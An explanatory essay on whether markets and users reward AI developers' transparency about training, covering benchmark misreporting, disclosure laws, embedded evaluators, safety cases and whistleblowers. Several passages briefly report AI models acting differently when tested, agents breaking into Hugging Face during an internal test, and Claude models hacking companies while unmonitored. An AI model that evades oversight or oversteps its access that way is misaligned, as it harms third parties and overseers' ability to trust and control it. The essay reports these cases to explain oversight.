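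In February 2026 Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude, and attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied that K3 was trained on such material. Investors, who could see K3's scores but could not check its training data, still sold competitors' shares as if K3 showed real strength. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion.

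### Studies of many releases

Studies that average over many releases are less affected by unrelated news on any one day. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. In the three days around a release by one of the five, the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points on average. Around the other releases, the difference was about 0.3 points. Investors evidently pay more attention when a leading developer releases a model, but the comparison doesn't show whether they care how much the developer discloses.

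*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open (with downloadable weights) and 24 closed. The interest rate on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. The effect on share prices was too noisy to interpret with confidence.

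Bond investors therefore seem to have treated open and closed models differently, though it's not clear why. They may have expected the profits from the two kinds of model to go to different people. The result doesn't show that they rewarded openness about training, because developers can release a model's weights without disclosing how they trained it. It also depends on release dates being unrelated to other events that move bond prices.

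His study is also relevant to the idea that AI development is a race. Bond prices did not react meaningfully differently depending on a model's score, its distance from the best model available, or whether forecasters had changed their predictions of when AGI would arrive. If bond investors had been treating each release as news about who was winning, at least one of these factors would probably have affected how prices reacted.

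No published event study appears to have measured how an AI developer's value changes when outsiders discover that it concealed something about training. Such a study would have been difficult until recently. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was private until November 2026. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious AI scandal might barely affect their share prices.

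### Funding for secretive developers

Safe Superintelligence is an extreme example of investors backing a company that discloses very little. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started it with two others in June 2024. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. Three months later, with about ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported value of $5 billion. By April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, though it still had no product and had published almost nothing about its methods.

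Sutskever's record is the most likely explanation, since he had helped produce several of the field's most important results. Investors relied on their trust in him personally instead of disclosure by the company, so the case isn't evidence that investors don't care about trust.

OpenAI has also kept most of its training practices secret and has had no trouble attracting money. In September 2026 it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report listed in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). But OpenAI had a very popular product, which could easily have outweighed any concern about secrecy.

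Investors may tolerate secrecy for two further reasons. Large investors can ask for confidential briefings before they commit money, so a company that is secretive in public may be more open with them. They may also prefer that the company keep its methods from competitors, because this protects the value of their investment.

Belief in a race to AGI can lead investors to back a company even when they distrust it. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth a hundred times its current value and will otherwise fail. The expected return is five times the investment. If the investor learns that the company has misled people and lowers their estimate of that chance to 2.5%, the expected return is still two and a half times the investment. An investor who expected to earn 10% from an ordinary company would be much more likely to pull out after the same discovery.

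These examples also leave out companies that failed. Developers that could not raise money because investors distrusted them would mostly be unknown to the public, so the success of a few secretive companies can't show that secrecy does a company no harm.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta spent more on AI after releasing Llama 4. At the end of April 2025, less than a month after the launch, it raised its planned capital spending for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division. It also offered researchers at other companies very large pay packages.

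Somebody at Meta does seem to have been punished for the misleading benchmark entry. Yann LeCun says Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved after the fudged results, and Meta soon put others in charge. But Llama 4 was also a disappointing model, so Zuckerberg might have reorganised the team even if it had reported every score honestly. Public evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

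Meta's share price doesn't show whether investors punished the company over Llama 4. Meta released the model on a Saturday, two days after new American tariffs had sent stock markets into a steep fall. By the end of July its shares had reached a record high, largely because its advertising business was doing well. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders could not have forced him to change course.

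#### Downloads of Llama and Qwen

People who use downloadable models can switch developers more easily than a developer's shareholders can replace its chief executive. Meta announced in 2024 that people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times, according to Björkegren. By autumn 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family had overtaken Llama in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

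Developers' move away from Llama has simpler explanations than a loss of trust in Meta. Qwen was already gaining before Llama 4. Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025 in many sizes, some small enough for a laptop, under a licence with few restrictions. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models had 109 billion weights, too many for most personal computers, and its licence was stricter. Download counts are also a rough measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same model many times.

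The benchmark affair may have sped up developers' move from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen, but Alibaba scored slightly lower than Meta on the 2025 transparency index.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The risks listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which some people inside Anthropic also worry about.

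The prospectus also treats reputation as a business risk. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, because it had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

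A prospectus is more credible than a press release on such matters because investors can sue over misleading statements. But the risk of a lawsuit also encourages lawyers to list everything that might go wrong, so a warning that customers could leave is not evidence that many have. And the harm in this case would come from a political dispute, not from anything Anthropic had concealed about training.

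Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is largely meant to inform investors, but its narrow focus illustrates the gap that the British study found. The law requires Anthropic to tell buyers of its shares what might cost them money, and outsiders have no equivalent document. Anthropic's legal form offers outsiders some protection because, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects.

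The warnings did not deter many investors. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press. That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously may be part of its appeal to investors, but its business gives them other reasons to buy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, to a still high 45% in three months, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly blamed the products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that users disliked several of its Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with the retention of data that customers send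 to a model. This is a matter of trust, but it concerns the customers' own data. These explanations for the slowdown are one observer's judgement, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

### Experiments on users' trust

Experiments can show whether information about training itself changes people's opinions, because researchers can show it to some participants and withhold it from others.

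For *In AI We Trust?* (2019), participants read about situations in which an AI system helped to make a decision. Those who were also told how its makers had trained and tested the model rated the system as considerably more trustworthy and more technically competent. One participant who was not told this found it "disconcerting that the data used to train the AI is not available".

*Trust in AutoML* (2020) found a similar response among specialists. Data scientists rated software that builds models automatically as more trustworthy when it displayed charts of the input data and of the steps it had taken to prepare that data.

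More information does not always increase trust. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) told some participants that a model was biased. These disclosures had little effect on trust when the model used a protected characteristic directly, but when it used a stand-in for one, full disclosure together with an explanation of the model's decisions often made participants trust it less. This reaction was sensible, but it gives a company with a biased model a reason not to disclose the bias.

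People can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they learn. Some interviewees in *EUCA* (2021) said they would trust a system more if its training dataset were larger, because they saw size as a sign of experience. By that reasoning, the seven million books Anthropic took from pirate sites would make its system more trustworthy. Other interviewees relied on the company's reputation.

These experiments support a narrow causal claim that showing people information about training can change how they rate a system. The systems were mostly simpler than today's chatbots, and giving a high rating is easier than paying for a product. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues did measure choices, and in it accuracy figures alone helped people considerably. None of these studies tested what happens when a company refuses to describe its training, or when people learn that it lied.

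### What users and business buyers want

Few ordinary users look at system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, so most are unlikely to notice what the reports omit. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI and 94 people who build products with it. Only 29% of the users had used or heard of system cards, compared with 73% of the builders.

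All three groups said they wanted information about training data, and this information was among the features with the largest gap between importance and availability. But when asked what mattered most in an AI tool, they chose accurate answers and protection of their personal data. Of the 400 survey participants, 112 didn't know whether their usual tool provided information about its training data.

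The builders' answers are the best guide to what business buyers want. Smith and colleagues asked them to imagine choosing between AI models for a product, and to pick the three kinds of information they would find most useful. For this choice, 77% picked at least one item about governance, a category that included training data, independent audits and privacy policies, compared with 56% for an everyday task. No single item rose significantly, so the result doesn't show that buyers specifically demand to know about training data.

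Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies have more formal requirements. Taboga lists documented handling of data, the ability to audit a system, control over which country the data stay in, and a supplier they can hold liable. Most of these concern what happens to the customer's own information. Buyers also want indemnification, a promise that the supplier will cover certain legal claims. If a developer promises to pay when an author sues over training data, the contract can protect the customer without any public disclosure, and the customer has less need to know what the data were.

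These requirements may help explain why developers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more than others. But people don't always pay for what they say they need, and price visibly affects their choices. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can easily send work to different models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its traffic in January 2026 and 23% in July. Much of the growth in traffic went to cheaper open models, many of them Chinese. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

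OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so they don't represent banks or hospitals. The four companies' closed models also handled almost three times as much text in July as in January, because the market grew so fast. Lower prices are a simpler explanation for the shift than disclosure, although DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose somewhat more than Anthropic about how they build their models.

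Ordinary users also have practical reasons for their choices. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), people who used ChatGPT rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for adopting it than better answers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit posts around model releases and found that a new weekly usage limit was one of the main topics after Anthropic released Claude 4.1.

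The AI industry's secrecy has not stopped large American companies from adopting AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. The share might have risen faster if companies trusted developers more.

### The ChatGPT cancellations of 2026

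The clearest case of users turning against an AI developer was over a military agreement, not training. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would supply AI for the US military's classified networks. The government had just cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The next day, the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app from their phones was 295% higher than the day before, according to data from the analytics company Sensor Tower cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). New downloads fell 13%, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose 775%, and Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

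The evidence about the cause rests on timing, but it is unusually persuasive. The jump came within a day of the announcement, and a campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to leave because of it. A sudden problem with the product would not explain why so many people moved to the one company that had refused the same work.

The size of the reaction is much less clear. Sensor Tower's percentage compares one day's removals with the previous day's, so it doesn't show how many people removed the app. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* wrongly described 9% as the app's normal daily loss of users, when it was the average change in the number of removals from one day to the next. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reported that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide. People who removed the app could also have kept their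 subscriptions and continued using ChatGPT in a browser.

Removals stayed high for at least a few days, averaging about three times the previous month's level from 28 February to 3 March. Sensor Tower's early figures end on 3 March, so they can't show how many people came back or how long the boycott lasted.

The boycott did not stop OpenAI from growing. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion total weekly users in September 2026. The two counts may not cover the same products, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott. But new users more than made up for any lasting effect it had.

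The boycott did put pressure on OpenAI. Sam Altman admitted that the company "shouldn’t have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. Users can therefore influence a developer without doing lasting damage to its business, at least when the issue is easy to understand and a good alternative is free to download.

Many of those who left probably objected to what OpenAI had openly agreed to do, rather than believing that it had lied. People chose Claude as the more ethical product even though Anthropic had settled with authors less than six months earlier over books it had pirated.

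## What evidence could justify trust when training stays confidential?

Customers and investors rarely penalise a developer for secrecy, so anyone who needs to know whether its claims are true has to check them another way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, based mainly on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. Lawmakers have added confidential reports to regulators and penalties for false statements. None of these measures covers everything a developer might conceal, and most expose some of its secrets.

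### Public disclosure

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, companies list the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they crawled (ranked by how much content they took), and state whether they trained on their own users' data. They also list the commercially available models that generated any synthetic data, so a company that distilled a rival's model should have to name the rival. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

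A company can comply without revealing its methods. It reports the total amount of text only in very broad ranges, and it doesn't have to name the publishers it paid or explain how it mixed and filtered the data. This protects trade secrets, but an author can't find out whether the data included her book, and readers can't tell whether the company left out a source.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires similar information. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic have published statements that describe their data mostly by broad category.

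xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. No later ruling appears to have blocked the law. The decision was preliminary, so xAI could still win with a more specific account of what it would lose.

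How well companies comply has rarely been measured. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Most of the difference came from disclosures about matters such as usage policies rather than training. The Code was only a few months old, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the Code's effect.

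### Confidential reports to regulators

Developers can show a regulator facts that would help competitors if published. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code agree to keep a standard form describing each model, including the computing power used to train it, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code also has chapters on copyright and on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta and xAI must still obey the AI Act, but they must show in some other way that they do.

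California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

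SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose their training data, and the frameworks it requires them to publish can leave gaps. For example, OpenAI applies its framework to the models it has released, but to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

Published safety frameworks let outsiders accuse a developer of breaking a specific commitment, rather than only complain that a model seems unsafe. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

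Confidential reporting has its own drawbacks. A regulator's files become a target for spies, and its staff need the expertise to recognise a misleading report. The public also has to trust the regulator instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the regulator is competent and has no stake in the company's success, but outsiders can't easily check either.

### Penalties for false statements

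SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. These rules usually wouldn't cover a false claim about a benchmark score or the source of books used in training, but consumer or investor fraud laws might.

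The European penalties are larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving the AI Office misleading information. Under the Act's timetable, this power began only in August 2026.

How well a penalty deters lying depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a false safety claim would earn a developer $20 million and has a 5% chance of being exposed. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million (20 ÷ 0.05) to make the lie unprofitable. SB 53's maximum is far too small, but a penalty of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion, which is enough. If inspections raised the chance of exposure to 50%, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough.

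Penalties for lying don't force a company to reveal any trade secrets, so they compromise confidentiality less than the other tools do. But they make vague statements safer than precise ones, and a developer's lawyers may advise it to say less. A ban on lying therefore works best alongside a duty to disclose.

### Outside testing

Outside testers can check a developer's claims, but what they learn depends on which model they test and when. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testers have often seen only a model's final version, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it gains from wider access, but recent accidents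 support its argument. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and examining the finished product could not have caught this.

Developers also sometimes run models internally without the safeguards that protect the public. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the Hugging Face test. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute, told reporters that published safety tests may therefore not represent how developers use their models. As with Meta's customised Maverick, a true result about one version of a model can mislead people about another.

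Like Anthropic, OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit "embedded" evaluators with employee-like access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate disputes. It also argues that embedding can be more secure than other kinds of deep access, because sensitive material stays on the developer's premises.

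#### What OpenAI's evaluators may see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of these organisations have published terms that show how much an outside check can depend on the contract.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will see the models' raw reasoning, records of earlier training runs and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will not publish results about internal models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. However, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether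 the removals affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and a place to work from OpenAI, but no payment.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI comes closer to checking training itself. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give the team access to relevant training data and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish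 it independently.

METR plans to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

These terms fall short of what Sam Altman promised on 12 September, as Mowshowitz points out, and Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like". They also fall short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends. They are still considerably better than a test of a finished model. The evaluators' right to describe their limits is especially valuable, because if OpenAI withholds something important, readers should at least learn that the evaluators asked for it.

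None of this work is designed to find out whether OpenAI had the right to use its training data. An evaluator could see a file of copied books and have no reason to mention it in a report about deception. Evaluators may also soften their criticism because they want the company to invite them back. Permanent access required by law would reduce that pressure. OpenAI has supported California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, which could be a step toward such access.

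### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. For example, a developer might claim that a training run can't give a model access to the internet. It would support this with smaller claims, such as that the computers have no outside connection, that monitors would detect an attempt to create one, and that staff could stop the run in time, and give evidence for each. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of judging a general assurance.

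OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It gives early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company was using safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

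OpenAI has adopted safety cases but does not yet meet the standard that other industries expect. This is a useful step because people can later compare a written argument with events. Whether a safety case justifies trust depends on who examines it, because a developer that writes its own can choose favourable evidence and overlook the rest.

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice on the safety case, had signed it off without proper scrutiny. An outside examiner therefore helps only if it checks the safety case closely. Transluce's staff will have access to some of OpenAI's safety case documents,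 but their main task is to assess OpenAI's tests, so it isn't clear how thoroughly they will check the arguments in them.

Publishing a safety case reveals relatively few trade secrets, since much of the argument concerns locks, monitors and procedures. The supporting evidence is harder to share, because details of how a monitor works could help an attacker or a model avoid it.

### Whistleblowers

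Employees can reveal things that no test would find, such as an instruction to ignore a bad result. But they can also be mistaken, see only part of a decision, or want revenge. The anonymous accusation about Llama 4's training, for example, remains unproved.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Someone who found pirated books in the training data would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because copyright infringement isn't a catastrophic risk.

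Contracts can discourage people from speaking even when the law protects them. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes.

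OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give details or link the dismissals to METR. In a public statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

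Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its rules as the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in force at the time.

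The other two cases seem to involve different conduct. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

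The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal are partly compatible. OpenAI could have approved of his contact with METR and still objected to a particular document he shared. It could also have used a minor breach as an excuse to remove someone whose openness had become inconvenient. In either case, an employer might keep the details private for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence. The messages Korbak sent and the rules in force at the time would be much stronger evidence, and an independent investigator could examine both without publishing them.

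Later events partly fit both sides' views. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced further work with METR, which counts against the first fear. But its new agreements gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised, which is consistent with the second.

Whoever is right, the case shows a gap in the law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR, so an employee who tells an outside evaluator too much may have to depend on the employer's goodwill. If employees can't tell what they may share, they will probably share less, and the evaluator's report will be less reliable. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Doing so would reveal almost no trade secrets.

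### The case for near-total openness

Some people think these partial checks leave too much power with too few people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a developer would probably hide the first AGI for months while using it to build something stronger. Perhaps a few dozen people would decide whether the system was under control, and they would have strong motives to believe it was. Nobody else would know enough to correct them if they were wrong, and even if they were right, they would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

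Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now believes rivals are already racing nearly as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will discover what American companies are doing anyway. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than the US Congress did. He proposes that companies report the abilities of their best internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them, and publish safety cases that employees could criticise freely. He does not propose that they publish model weights.

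The AI 2040 transparency plan goes much further. It would make nearly all the algorithms, code and experiments of frontier projects public almost immediately, as part of an agreement between the United States and China to develop AI safely. The weights and a significant part of the training data would still be secret. Data could leave the research centres only at about one megabyte per second, with a public record of everything sent. At that rate, copying out a model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take at least 23 days.

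One objection to openness is that it helps dangerous people as well as honest critics. The plan's own very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under full openness, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. Its supporters accept the additional leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and because they would limit the discovery of new algorithms in the first place.

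Kokotajlo's point about spying answers only part of the objection. A major intelligence service may already have a developer's secrets, but a criminal group or a weaker competitor probably doesn't, and publication would give them access. Without an agreement to slow down, rivals could also use published methods immediately. The case for publishing safety arguments and test results is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing algorithms, at least until such an agreement exists.

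Publishing the training data would also leave some doubt, because research in 2026 found that data that passes safety screening can still misalign a model.

### Judging a fictional developer

Larkfield is an invented company that makes a popular AI model. It won't name its data sources. Two years ago it advertised a benchmark score from a specially tuned version of a model and admitted this only after outsiders noticed. This year it let independent testers work in its offices for four months and left them free to describe the limits of their access. The testers confirmed its safety claims about its released model. They didn't repeat its benchmark tests or look into copyright, and they saw little of its unreleased models.

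The table lists four claims separately because a single score for Larkfield's trustworthiness would hide the differences between these facts. Each claim starts with a 20% chance of being unreliable, or odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratios in the middle columns are invented.

| Larkfield's claim | Hidden data sources | Misreported benchmark | Testers' findings | Chance the claim is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
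| It had the right to use its training data | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 43% |
| Its latest benchmark score is accurate | 1 | 6 | 1 | 60% |
| Its released model is as safe as it says | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Its unreleased models are as safe as it says | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 29% |

For the released model, multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 2 and then by 0.2 gives 0.1, or a chance of about 9%. The old benchmark affair raises doubts about safety, though less than about benchmarks, because faults in one kind of claim are only weak evidence of faults in another. The testers' findings more than offset these doubts for the released model, but they barely reduce doubts about the unreleased models and don't reduce doubts about the data.

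The undisclosed sources matter mainly to people with a stake in the data. A 43% chance doesn't prove that Larkfield used pirated books, but a business that builds a product on its model should ask for a contract that covers copyright claims. An author should not accept Larkfield's assurance that it respected her rights.

Larkfield's advertised score is not a good reason to choose its model. A customer can test the model on its own work, or Larkfield can let the testers run the benchmark again on the version it sells. If the testers got the same score, and a match were ten times as likely when the advertised score was reliable as when it was unreliable, the chance that it was unreliable would fall from 60% to about 13%.

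How much doubt is acceptable depends on what could go wrong. A 9% chance that the safety claims are unreliable might be tolerable for an office that uses the model to draft letters, but it would be far too high for a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses. The laboratory should ask for further tests of the specific risks it faces. A government deciding whether Larkfield may keep training a more powerful model should give little weight to the good report on the released model and send inspectors to examine the new one.
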